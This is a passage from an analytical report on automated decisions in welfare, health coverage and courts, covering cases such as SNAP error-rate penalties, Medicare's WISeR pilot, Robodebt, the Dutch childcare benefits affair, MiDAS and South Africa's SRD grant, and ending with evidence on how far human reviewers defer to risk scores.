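States' bills will also depend partly on luck, because USDA estimates each state's error rate from a fairly small sample of cases. Brookings' *The SNAP state cost shift policy leaves the program’s existence to chance* argues that the uncertainty is large relative to the width of the bands. If the standard error is one percentage point, a state with a true rate of 7% has about a 16% chance of being measured below 6% and paying nothing, and the same chance of being measured above 8% and paying at least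 twice what it would owe at 7%.

### Why stricter checks pay as well as accurate ones

The error rate covers only households that receive benefits. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a progressive think tank, points out that the rate therefore does not count eligible families whom a state wrongly turns away (CBPP, 2026).

Imagine a state that issues $1 billion in benefits with $80 million in errors, an error rate of 8%. Families with irregular earnings receive $200 million of the benefits and account for $40 million of the errors. The state could train its staff and improve its software until errors fell to $66.7 million. That would lower its error rate to 6.7% and its share of the cost from $100 million to $50 million.

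Alternatively, the state could demand so many documents that half the families with irregular earnings gave up. Benefits would fall to $900 million and errors to $60 million, which is also a 6.7% error rate. The state would pay 5% of the smaller total, or $45 million. Driving eligible people away would save it $5 million more than getting their payments right, even though it handled the remaining cases no more accurately than before.

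An agency can use AI for either strategy, but the two lead to different cut-offs. In the earlier example, the agency checked applications with at least a 10% chance of error because finding an error saved $300. If the threat of a penalty makes finding an error worth $1,000 to the state, the cut-off falls to 3%. Many more families then have to prove their income again, even though the eligibility rules are the same.

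CBPP reports that some states have already tried to cut errors partly by making SNAP harder for eligible families to get. ProPublica found that more than 400,000 people in Arizona, nearly 47% of participants, lost benefits as an underfunded agency applied the new law. This shows how far enrollment can fall when an agency is under this kind of pressure. But the law also tightened eligibility rules, so the figure does not show how many of those people still qualified, and it is not evidence about AI.

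Staff are also becoming more expensive for states. From fiscal 2027, the federal government reimburses 25% of states' administrative costs instead of 50%, according to USDA guidance, so a state pays $75 of every $100 spent on a caseworker, up from $50. This makes software that promises to help existing staff handle more work more attractive.

There is a serious case for making states pay something, because a state that bears none of the cost of benefits has little financial reason to prevent overpayments. Turman (2026), in *States Are Working to Reduce SNAP Payment Errors*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, urges Congress not to let high-error states keep billing federal taxpayers for improper benefits. But this argument supports a penalty for errors in general, and the current measure leaves out wrongful denials, which hurt eligible families most. Congress could keep the incentive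 and remove much of the distortion by counting them too.

### Paying contractors from savings in Medicare

The government can also write the reward into a vendor's contract. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, launched a pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. It covers 13 services in six states, including some nerve stimulators and steroid injections for pain. Doctors who want assurance that Medicare will pay must ask for approval beforehand, a process called prior authorisation. Private companies use AI to help assess the requests.

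The government has good reasons to look at these services. CMS chose them because it thought them prone to fraud, waste or harm to patients. When it announced the pilot, it cited an estimate that Medicare spent up to $5.8 billion in 2022 on services with little or no clinical benefit. Traditional Medicare generally pays doctors for each service, which gives them a financial reason to provide more than patients need. WISeR does not change what Medicare covers, and patients and doctors can appeal. CMS maintains that licensed clinicians make every decision not to pay, according to Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny*, so the software can recommend a denial but should not be able to issue one alone.

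Critics object mainly to how CMS pays the vendors. In September 2026 EFF published about 1,000 pages of records from its lawsuit. The records confirm that vendors earn money for requests they deny, unless an appeal reverses the denial. CMS points to its quality scores, based on the speed and accuracy of vendors' decisions, as a safeguard, but a low score reduces a vendor's pay by only 5–10%.

That penalty is weak. A vendor whose pay is cut by the full 10% still earns more than it would with a good score if it raises the value of its unreversed denials by more than about 11% (0.9 × 1.11 ≈ 1). With a 5% cut, the break-even point is about 5%. A careless vendor could therefore earn more than a careful one if enough patients did not appeal. CMS can also discipline vendors in other ways, and it required one, Virtix, to submit a corrective action plan. The risk of losing the contract may restrain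 vendors more than the quality score does.

The records show that two companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that Virtix denied more than it approved. Those numbers alone do not prove that the denials were wrong, because CMS picked these services on suspicion of overuse, and many denials would be expected if it was right. The evidence of delay is stronger. Vendors were supposed to answer within 72 hours but missed that target for a significant number of requests, one of which went unanswered for 83 days. Doctors in Ohio wrote on feedback forms that patients were crying in pain while they waited. People with complaints are more likely to fill in such forms, but the status reports confirm the long waits.

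The launch went badly. About a month before it, Innovaccer, the vendor for Ohio, warned CMS that it had not fully tested its software, which would lack some functions. CMS kept to the launch date, so Innovaccer said it would automatically approve every request until the software was ready. In those weeks, a patient's chance of approval could depend on which company held the contract for her state.

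EFF released more than 800 further pages of records in October (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026, *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*). What the AI contributes to the decisions is still largely unknown. The most useful test would be for independent doctors to review a random sample of approvals and denials without seeing the vendor's answer, because appeals reveal only the mistakes that someone made the effort to challenge. The findings would matter more if the programme grew. A planning document from June 2025 lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances among the services that CMS could add in later years.

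## Public agencies: automated benefit and debt decisions

In Medicare's WISeR pilot, a clinician is supposed to make every decision to deny payment. Many benefits agencies stopped having a person decide ordinary cases decades ago, long before vendors offered them AI.

In 1980 the political scientist Michael Lipsky used the term "street-level bureaucrats" for public employees, such as welfare workers and police officers, who deal with people directly and have considerable discretion over what happens to them. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how computers replaced such officials in two parts of the Dutch government.

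Officials in the student grants department once knew many of the students and sometimes phoned to ask how they were getting on. They also gave women less than men on the grounds that women could sew their own clothes, and a head of department who saw a student arrive by car decided that anyone with a car could pay for their own education. The department began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. To automate one step, it had to standardise the steps before it, so officials had less and less to judge. By the early 1980s they mostly pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal. After a 1986 law set out the assessment in detail, staff typed in the forms and the computer decided. A person looked at the case only if the student objected. Later the students entered the data themselves.

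Bovens and Zouridis call the last stage a system-level bureaucracy and the one before it a screen-level bureaucracy.

| | Street-level | Screen-level | System-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the computer does | Stores records | Assesses cases | Runs the whole process |
| Human involvement in individual cases | Full | Partial | None |
| Key staff | Case managers | Production managers | System designers |

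Somebody still has to decide what a vague phrase in the law means. In a system-level bureaucracy a designer does so once, for everyone, before any applicant appears. The designers of the student grants system chose one reading of the rules on travel expenses, for example, and a court later rejected it. If 500 caseworkers each handle 400 claims, one who misreads a rule gets at most 400 claims wrong, while a designer who misreads it can get all 200,000 wrong. (The designer's mistake is also easier to correct, once somebody has found it.)

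Designers also decide which circumstances the system can take into account. Dutch drivers could once get a speeding fine reduced by proving that a road sign was missing. In 1990 the government moved most traffic fines out of criminal law, and from then on neither the law nor the collection agency allowed that argument. The government later left these fines largely to cameras and computers.

Bovens and Zouridis saw some benefits in the change. A computer does not take into account what an official might notice from the window, such as who has a car. They also cite research that found the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when software fully supported them. They limit their account to agencies that handle large numbers of cases under "if this, then that" rules, and leave open whether it extends to teaching or policing.

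*Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) cites research suggesting that staff at these agencies also still exercise some discretion out of sight, for instance in how they enter the facts of a case. The paper also describes agencies whose computers use each other's data. The Dutch tax authority's computers decide about 90% of 11 million returns a year, and other agencies use the resulting official income figures to means-test their payments. A mistake at one agency can therefore reduce a payment from another.

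### Why claimants cannot refuse

A benefit claimant usually has only one agency to apply to, whereas a warehouse picker who dislikes her employer's software can at least look for an employer without it. In the earlier calculation, a large enough harm made quitting worthwhile, but no harm does when there is only one agency, because the claimant has nowhere else to apply.

People can avoid an agency's software by not claiming benefits, but they need the money for food and rent. Stopping may not protect past claimants either. Unlike a company that rejects a job applicant, a government can pursue them for old debts and take the money from their wages or tax refunds.

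Taxpayers have a fair interest in checks on benefits. A legislature can justify these checks by authorising them, but only if the agency does what the legislature authorised.

### Robodebt in Australia

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government ran a scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments of social security going back to 2010–11. It used fixed rules, with no learned model. The system compared the earnings people had reported to the benefits agency each fortnight with the annual earnings employers had reported to the tax office. If the two didn't match and the person didn't supply better evidence, the system spread the annual figure evenly across the fortnights it covered and recalculated the benefit to produce a debt.

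Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13. She claims benefits only when she has no work, and correctly reports earning nothing. Her annual income is A$26,000, so averaging assigns her A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights. Assume a simplified benefit of A$600 a fortnight, reduced by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150.

| | Earnings in each fortnight on benefits | Benefit due each fortnight | Benefit due over 13 fortnights |
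|---|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$0 | A$600 | A$7,800 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$175 | A$2,275 |

Averaging annual income could lead the government to tell a claimant she owed A$5,525 when she owed nothing. The annual total would be correct, but her benefit depends on when she earned the money. Averaging works reliably only for people with steady earnings, and many claimants move in and out of work. Recipients of Newstart and Youth Allowance, benefits for unemployed and young people, made up 75% of those affected by robodebt. Between 20% and 40% of people receiving these benefits also had earnings at the time, according to The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*.

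Officials had matched tax data before Robodebt, but they treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. Robodebt left recipients to prove the debt wrong. In a passage that Self-Employed Australia reproduces, the public inquiry into the scheme criticised the government for expecting people to prove what they had earned up to five years earlier, even though nobody had given them a reason to keep the evidence.

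Ministers and senior officials could have stopped the scheme at any time, and they had plenty of warning. The New Daily (2023) reported that the inquiry heard officials ignored serious questions and advice about whether it was legal. A tribunal repeatedly rejected income averaging in individual cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, but the scheme continued. Public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016. The government did not announce until November 2019 that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaging, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). The Federal Court ruled against the scheme that month.

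By then the government had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. The next government put the number of victims at more than 500,000, which may include people who received a demand but never paid. Mothers told the inquiry about children who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

The inquiry's report, published in July 2023, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in Prime Minister of Australia, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). It found that the way the scheme used averaging did not produce accurate results or follow the law on calculating income. The report made 57 recommendations, including that every new policy proposal should state whether it needs a change in the law, and that agencies should make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts (Royal Commission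 into the Robodebt Scheme, 2023). An expert who saw Robodebt's averaging rule could have found the fault with simple arithmetic.

The 2020 Robodebt settlement was worth about A$1.2 billion, mostly in repaid and cancelled debts, with A$112 million in compensation. The inquiry then found evidence that the settlement had not taken into account. In June 2026 a judge approved a further A$475 million for about 125,000 people, an average of A$3,800 each. Robodebt has now cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The new payments are due before the end of 2026, and the government planned a law to exempt them from tax and income tests (AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*).

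### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Unlike Robodebt, the Dutch childcare benefits affair involved a learned model, but the law caused much of the harm. The common description of it as a scandal about a discriminatory algorithm is therefore only partly right.

The Dutch tax authority paid parents an allowance towards their childcare bills in advance, based on the parents' own estimates, and parents had to pay the rest. For years the authority took the law to mean that a parent who could not prove she had paid her full share was entitled to nothing, and the country's highest administrative court agreed. A small gap in the paperwork could therefore lead to a demand to repay the whole year's allowance. If officials also decided that a parent had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, they refused her a payment plan.

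The learned model came into use in 2013. It used details of each application, including the applicant's income and, until 2018, whether she was a Dutch citizen, to produce a risk score. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications by hand but were not told why the scores were high. They could clear a parent whose papers were in order, but a parent who was missing a receipt was subject to the all-or-nothing rule.

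To separate the two effects, suppose childcare costs €10,000, the allowance covers €9,000, and a parent can prove that she paid only €600 of her €1,000 share. Suppose also that a high risk score triples her chance of a check from 2% to 6%. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she owes €9,000. Under a proportionate rule, the authority would recognise €9,600 of costs and pay 90% of that, or €8,640, so she would owe €360.

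| | Expected demand, 2% chance of a check | Expected demand, 6% chance of a check |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionate rule | €7.20 | €21.60 |
| All-or-nothing rule | €180 | €540 |

With these invented figures, the model triples the expected demand and the harsh rule multiplies it by 25. A fairer model would have spread the checks more evenly but left each debt the same size. Under a proportionate rule, the model would still have discriminated, but far fewer families would have lost their homes or savings.

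The affair also affected parents whom the model had not selected. In one of the best-known cases, investigators suspected a childminding agency of fraud and stopped the allowances of hundreds of parents who used it. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that officials had also used nationality in their own fraud investigations, so removing the model would not have ended the discrimination.

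As in Australia, insiders gave warnings. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised that it had treated the childminding agency's clients wrongly and should compensate them, but her superiors did not act on her advice. In October 2019 the administrative court reversed its position and held that the law did allow proportionate repayment. The all-or-nothing rule had therefore been a choice of interpretation. Bovens and Zouridis attribute similar choices to system designers, but officials and judges made this one.

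A parliamentary committee published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and offered each at least €30,000. The victim count includes everyone harmed by the recoveries, not only those harmed by the model.

### MiDAS in Michigan

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment insurance agency started using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which could accuse a claimant of fraud, find her guilty and set the penalty without any member of staff looking at the case. It applied fixed rules to claimants' reports and employers' records. When these conflicted, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account that she had stopped checking when her benefits ended. If she did not reply within about ten days, it issued a finding of fraud.

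According to the record in a lawsuit by claimants, MiDAS could also spread a worker's earnings evenly over three months. Someone who lost her job halfway through that period would then appear to have been working while she claimed benefits, which is the same error as Robodebt's on a smaller scale.

Fraud carried a penalty of up to four times the disputed benefits, on top of repayment. A claimant wrongly accused of fraudulently collecting $2,000 could be billed $10,000 before interest, and the state could take the money from her wages and tax refunds.

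When the state later reviewed the fraud findings, 85% of the 40,195 that MiDAS had made alone were wrong. (A figure of 93% also circulates, from an earlier review of about 22,000 cases.) The 85% covers only fraud findings and does not measure how often MiDAS handled ordinary claims correctly. Staff had some part in another 22,589 findings, and 44% of those were wrong. Staff may have received a different mix of cases, so the lower error rate cannot be credited entirely to them, and a rate of 44% suggests that they often accepted the software's conclusions.

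A claimant who knew about the process could stop it by answering in time or appealing. Otherwise, only the agency could stop it. The agency ended the fully automated findings in 2015, after claimants sued. It overturned roughly 44,000 findings in all and refunded about $21 million. In 2022, Michigan's Supreme Court allowed claimants to seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional rights, and the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle the case.

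### Choosing whom to review in the UK

Agencies now tend to use software to pick cases for staff to examine. Some US states, for example, buy risk scores for SNAP cases. In November 2026 the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) was running a limited live test of a similar model, which helps choose which claims for Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, to review.

The model is used for decision support, and a mistake by it is much less serious than a false debt. But a claimant under review usually has to produce several months of bank statements, and her payments can stop if she doesn't produce them in time.

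An earlier DWP model gives some reason for concern. It uses machine learning to look for fraud in requests for advances, the loans that support new claimants until their first payment. In February 2024 the department's own analysis found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department had not tested for disparities by race, sex or religion. The public learned of the disparities only that December, through documents obtained by the Public Law Project, a legal charity. The department argued that using the model remained reasonable and proportionate because an official takes the final decision. How much protection that gives depends on how readily officials defer to the model's score.

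Small trials can also overstate how well a model works. A pilot of another DWP model, which picked out housing benefit claims for checks, had suggested that most of the claims it flagged would contain errors, but about two-thirds of those it flagged over three years were correct. Amsterdam abandoned a welfare model after a live pilot.

To get reliable results from the current test, the DWP could review some randomly chosen claims alongside those the model selects. Suppose 40% of the model's selections contain an error, compared with 20% of the random ones. The model would then find errors at twice the rate of random selection. But if only 25% of the claims it selects from disabled people contained an error, 75 of every 100 reviews of disabled people would be unnecessary, compared with 60 of every 100 overall. A single accuracy figure would not show that difference, just as pymetrics' pooled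 results did not show the disparities in particular jobs.

### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about US$23, to adults under 60 with almost no income. About 8 million people receive it. The government created it in May 2020, during the first Covid-19 lockdown, and took applications electronically because it had to reach millions of people without meeting them.

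At first the social security agency, Sassa, checked applicants against public databases, such as tax and unemployment insurance records, some of which were badly out of date. A Sassa manager, Brenton van Vrede, admitted to the investigative group Open Secrets that "a lot of people got excluded that should not have been excluded". The agency then turned to the banks, as May (2026) explains in *Digital Profiteers (Part One)*. Every month Sassa sends the banks a file of names. The banks add up the money paid into each person's account in the previous month and report whether it exceeded R624. If it did, Sassa can refuse the grant for that month.

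Van Vrede called this "a program that sums up all the money that came into your bank account" and said it had little chance of error. The program may well add correctly, but a deposit is not necessarily income. Buhle Sibya, an unemployed mother, had received the grant since 2021 and lost it in January 2023 because the check showed additional income. She testified that the only money she had received was R1,000 towards her mother's funeral.

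She could appeal, but the rules did not let applicants submit new evidence, so an appeal could do little more than repeat the same check. According to Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*, the organisations that took the government to court say that Sassa rejected 99% of appeals and that the databases' rate of wrongful exclusion was 33%. Because appeals did not consider new evidence, the 99% figure is a poor measure of how many of the original refusals were right.

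In January 2025 Judge Leonard Twala (2025) of the High Court in Pretoria ruled for the organisations on most points. He declared the database checks, the bank checks, the online-only application and the ban on new evidence unconstitutional. He held that "income" means money a person receives regularly from work, business or investments, which would exclude a payment for a funeral. He concluded that the government was using the checks to limit spending and the number of recipients. The government had estimated that some 18.3 million people had incomes low enough to qualify, but it budgeted for far fewer.

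The court's figures suggest that the automated checks only partly explain the sharp fall in the number of recipients, though commentators sometimes blame them. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), for example, attributes a drastic reduction in successful applications to the updated digital process. Between March and April 2022, when new regulations took effect, approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. Nearly all of the drop came from people who did not apply, since applications fell from 15.8 million to 8.1 million and the share approved was 69% in both months. The requirement to apply online may have deterred some of them, and the government had also cut the income limit from R595 to R350, which it later raised to R624. By March 2023 the share approved had fallen to 59%, which is more consistent with stricter vetting, although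 the applicants may have changed too.

The government argues that no other method can establish people's income as reliably on this scale, and that it needs safeguards against fraud. At the appeal hearing on August 25, 2026, the Treasury warned that expanding the grant as the High Court had ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year. The judges asked whether people too poor to buy a phone should have to apply online (Damons, 2026, *South Africa*). The court had not ruled by November 25 (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*).

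The appeal suspends the High Court's order, so the monthly checks continue. Sassa's contracts with six banks run until July 2027. They also cover older people's, disability and child support grants, which the banks check every six months.

### When automation works

The Netherlands, where the childcare affair happened, also automates child benefit, apparently without comparable trouble. When parents register a birth, the municipality's computer sends the details to the agency that pays the benefit, whose computer prepares an application for the parents to check. In 2014, when the scheme had just under 2 million claimants, the computer decided 77% of cases, and officials handled those with an international element, missing data or a possible risk of fraud. Later increases, such as those for a second child, arrive automatically. Zouridis and colleagues do not report how much time this saves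 or how many more families get the money, but parents are probably less likely to miss out when they don't have to find and fill in a form.

The childcare allowance also paid quickly, so speed alone does not explain the difference. The allowance was based on estimates of income and childcare hours that could easily turn out wrong, and the authority corrected them afterwards by demanding money back. Child benefit depends mainly on the child's existence, age and residence, which the state already records fairly well. If each fact in a claim independently has a 98% chance of being right, a claim that needs two facts has a 96% chance of being entirely right, compared with 85% for a claim that needs eight.

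How an agency handles missing or conflicting facts also matters. With child benefit, these cases go to an official. Robodebt and MiDAS treated a person's silence as grounds for a debt, and the South African rules treated a deposit as income. The Dutch parents also see the data before the decision, whereas Sibya learned about hers from a refusal. None of these differences depends on how advanced the software is. An agency could add most of these safeguards to an existing system, though employing officials for difficult cases costs money, and agencies often automate to save money.

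Learned models can help too. During the pandemic Togo had no register of its poorest citizens, so its government worked with researchers and a charity, GiveDirectly, on a model that estimated poverty from patterns of mobile phone use. The government then sent cash to the phones of the people estimated to be poorest. Emily Aiken and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2022 that this approach wrongly excluded 4–21% fewer poor people than the alternatives the government had considered, which were to choose recipients by where they lived or what work they did. They also estimated that it made 9–35% more such errors than a full social register would have. Because the payments were new, a wrong score left people without extra money instead of in debt. The programme could not reach anyone without access to a phone.

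## Human reviewers and front-line discretion

Organisations that use software to judge people often defend it by saying that a person makes the decision. Workday says employers decide, Medicare says its clinicians do, and the UK's Department for Work and Pensions says the decision rests with the officials who handle requests for advances. This defence is sound if that person would notice a mistake and could correct it. If they approve whatever the software recommends, the person affected is little better off than if the decision were automated.

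### What counts as an effect

A system's effect is the share of decisions that the same person would have made differently without its output.

Organisations are more likely to know how often operators agree with the software, which is a different thing. Suppose two recruiters each judge 100 applications and agree with the software on 92 of them.

| | First recruiter | Second recruiter |
|---|---|---|
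| Decisions that would match the software's grade if she never saw it | 90 | 60 |
| Decisions that match after she sees it | 92 | 92 |
| Decisions the software changed | 2 | 32 |

The software changes 16 times as many decisions for the second recruiter, but the employer's records look the same for both. (The table assumes that seeing the grade never moves a recruiter away from it.)

Operators may also cite a score that did not influence their decision. Esthappan (2025), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed judges in four large US criminal courts and found that they used risk scores strategically to manage competing pressures. A judge who mentions a score only when it supports a decision she has already made raises the rate of agreement between judges and scores, even though the score did not affect her decision.

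Researchers can't observe the same person deciding the same case both with and without a score, so they compare similar cases. Comparing only totals can hide changes in individual decisions. Suppose software labels 100 of 200 benefit claims high-risk. Without the labels, caseworkers would refuse 40 claims in each group. With the labels, they refuse 60 of the high-risk claims and 20 of the others. The total is 80 refusals either way, but at least 40 decisions have changed.

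Judges in Virginia see risk scores when they sentence people for felonies. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that the scores led to longer sentences for defendants with higher scores and shorter ones for those with lower scores. Because these changes went in opposite directions, someone who looked only at the average sentence could have missed them.

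A large effect can be good or bad, depending on whether the software or the operator was right. The measure also misses cases that never reach the operator, such as applications a recruiter does not open because pymetrics did not recommend them.

### Automation bias and selective adherence

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Selective adherence is following advice when it fits one's prejudices and discounting it when it does not. If software wrongly flags two claimants for fraud, an official with automation bias accepts both flags. An official who adheres selectively accepts the flag on the claimant from a group he distrusts and looks into the other.

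Researchers tested for both in three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 people judged teachers using a prediction that conflicted with other evidence about them. Some participants believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. Participants followed the algorithm no more than the expert. A second experiment, with 904 people, also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants again followed the algorithm no more than the expert, but they were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance from either source when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority.

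The third experiment involved 1,345 civil servants and found neither bias. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits affair, and the researchers suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That may be right, but a single survey can't establish how long the alertness lasts. The test for automation bias also only compared algorithms with experts, so it would not have detected participants relying too much on both.

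Professionals seem to like advice that agrees with them. In an experiment reported in *‘Just like I thought’*, Dutch police officers used a realistic mock system for predicting crime. They trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own intuition, and explaining the recommendations did not change their trust. Officers like these may reject much bad advice, but they will also reject good advice that contradicts their prejudices. They could agree with the software often even if it had almost no effect on their decisions.

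Experiments with language models have found more deference. In 2025, researchers at the University of Washington had 528 people choose job candidates with recommendations from a simulated language model. Without recommendations, participants chose white and non-white candidates at about the same rate. When the recommendations strongly favoured one race, participants followed them up to about 90% of the time. Because the choices made without recommendations were balanced, most of the skew must have come from the recommendations. However, the participants were not professional recruiters and had no vacancy to fill.

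A trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, also from 2025, is closer to real work. All the doctors had been trained to use AI, and they diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. The researchers put errors into the advice that half of the doctors received on three of the cases. Those doctors averaged 73%, compared with 85% for the others. If they did as well as their colleagues on the three cases with sound advice, they scored about 62% on the three with flawed advice. So the doctors resisted much of the bad advice, but far from all of it. The trial had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether the doctors would have done better alone.

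### Bail decisions in Kentucky

Judges in Kentucky have been free to ignore their risk-assessment software, but for a while it still changed their decisions. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant must put up money to leave jail. Kentucky estimated the risk that a defendant would miss court or be rearrested with a points checklist that a clerk could have filled in by hand. According to the Minneapolis Fed, a score of 0–5 meant low risk, 6–13 moderate and 14–24 high.

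*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses a June 2011 policy change to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of the prediction behind it. Judges could see defendants' risk levels before the change, and the new policy added a recommendation not to require money from those at low or moderate risk.

One of her methods compares defendants on either side of the cut-off, before and after the change. Suppose, with invented figures, that judges used to set no money bail for 30% of defendants with 13 points and 28% of those with 14, and that the shares afterwards were 42% and 29%. The gap grew from 2 percentage points to 13, so the recommendation accounts for the increase of 11. Subtracting the earlier gap removes any lasting difference between the two groups.

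The policy also required judges to consider the risk level, which Albright estimated they had done in about 80% of cases before the change. Allowing for that, she found that the recommendation alone made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in borderline cases. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors, even though judges learned almost nothing new about them from a "low risk" label.

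Albright's results are consistent with the theory that a recommendation gives judges cover. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, part of the blame can go to whoever designed the recommendation. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found a similar pattern in the opposite direction. Judges were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before a re-election contest, and returned to normal soon afterwards. An election could make judges harsher without any software, so this is weaker evidence for the theory than Albright's.

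The effect in Kentucky did not last. Megan Stevenson, a law professor who studied the reform over a longer period than Albright, told The Intercept (2020) that judges were "going back to their prior ways". More than half of the initial improvement had disappeared by the start of 2016. Nobody oversaw how the scores were used, and judges faced no penalty for ignoring them.

*Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) cites research in which Kentucky judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. Racial disparities in release grew without an increase in total releases. This looks like selective adherence outside the laboratory, although judges may have reacted to details of the cases that the researchers could not see.

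Overrides can also make decisions worse on average. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) found that 90% of bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. This is strong evidence against relying on a human veto alone to make a system safe.

Overriding a risk tool is easier to defend where judges have aims besides prediction. In Virginia, following the tool would have lengthened young people's sentences, because they reoffend more. Judges often departed from it. Those departures are mistakes if the only goal is to predict crime, but not if the judge believes a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old.

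### The sentencing tool that judges ignored

Pennsylvania's judges went further and hardly used their tool. The state introduced the Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument in July 2020, after a decade of work. *Legitimacy and Risk Assessment at Sentencing* (2025) reports that this work included multiple public hearings. The instrument adds up points for factors such as age and previous convictions. Someone under 21 gets five points for age, and someone over 49 gets none. The total, from 0 to 18, determines whether the defendant counts as low, typical or high risk.

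The judge never sees the total. If the risk is low or high, the words "Additional Information" appear on the sentencing form to suggest that the judge order a report on the defendant's background. The reports were meant to help judges find people suited to alternatives to prison.

Pruss interviewed 15 criminal court judges in five counties, along with probation officers and staff of the state's sentencing commission. Only two of the judges regularly consulted the tool, and neither could remember it changing their mind about ordering a report. One judge did not believe the tool was in use and phoned a supervisor during the interview to check. Only 17% of the judges she approached took part, but those who agreed were probably more interested in such tools than the rest. The commission's figures also show no corresponding change in how often judges ordered reports.

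Distrust was only a secondary reason. A small majority of the judges supported risk tools at some stage of the criminal process, and one self-described "cheerleader" for them preferred a different tool. Most already had settled habits about when to order a report, and nearly half did not find the reports useful. Training had coincided with the start of the pandemic. Because of public opposition, the commission had also removed the most controversial features, including the display of scores, which left little that judges wanted.

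Opponents of the tool had in effect protected defendants from it before it reached a courtroom, though they did not recover the money or the years of work. Most people affected by software do not secure this kind of protection.

A judge's job makes it unusually easy to ignore a tool in this way. Many judges saw discretion as the point of the role, and one told Pruss they had been "elected to be a judge, not a robot". Judges faced no penalty for ignoring the tool. Doing so also saved time, because a report can take 60 days or more, and a defendant facing a short sentence might spend those weeks in jail waiting for it.

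If the tool had offered judges a finished sentence to approve, time pressure would have pushed them to accept it rather than ignore it. Busy people tend to do whatever takes the least effort, so they may ignore a suggestion that creates work but accept one that completes it. Evidence about judges is therefore a poor guide to how a caseworker on a temporary contract will act when the screen already shows the answer.

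### Operators with less room to disagree

Staff at the US insurer UnitedHealth had much less freedom, according to a lawsuit that the families of two dead patients filed in November 2023. The suit concerns nH Predict, software that estimates how long someone will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs allege that the company used these estimates to stop paying for care that doctors considered necessary. They also allege that it told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the prediction (less than five hours for a predicted stay of 20 days) and disciplined those who did not.

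If that is true, the employees were operators in name but had almost nothing to decide. UnitedHealth denies the allegation and says that nH Predict is a guide to the care a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of good faith to proceed. Those two claims rest on plan documents that said clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. To decide whether they did, a court would need to know how much the software influenced the decisions, and a doctor's signature on the denial is poor evidence of that.

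According to the complaint, patients who appealed won more than 90% of the time, its best-known figure, but only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. At those rates, patients would contest 20 of every 10,000 denials and win at least 18. Nobody has checked the other 9,980. They may include a much smaller share of mistakes, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, but they may also include thousands of mistakes.

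Australia's home care system limits assessors' discretion by using a formula to assign funding. Since November 2025, the Support at Home programme has given older people one of eight ongoing funding levels, from about A$11,000 to about A$78,000 a year. An assessor meets the applicant and completes a standard questionnaire, the Integrated Assessment Tool, and the formula converts the answers into a level.

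The assessor's judgement counts for more if she can change the level of help as well as the answers. Suppose she meets a man who can wash and dress himself but becomes dangerously confused at night, and the formula gives this little weight. If she can change the level, she can raise it and explain why. Otherwise, she can either report his condition accurately and leave him short of help, or exaggerate his trouble with washing. Some assessors would exaggerate, making the government's data less accurate in the cases the formula handles badly. But a fixed formula does prevent a generous assessor from giving one applicant more than a stricter colleague would give another with the same needs.

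### Green's objection to human oversight

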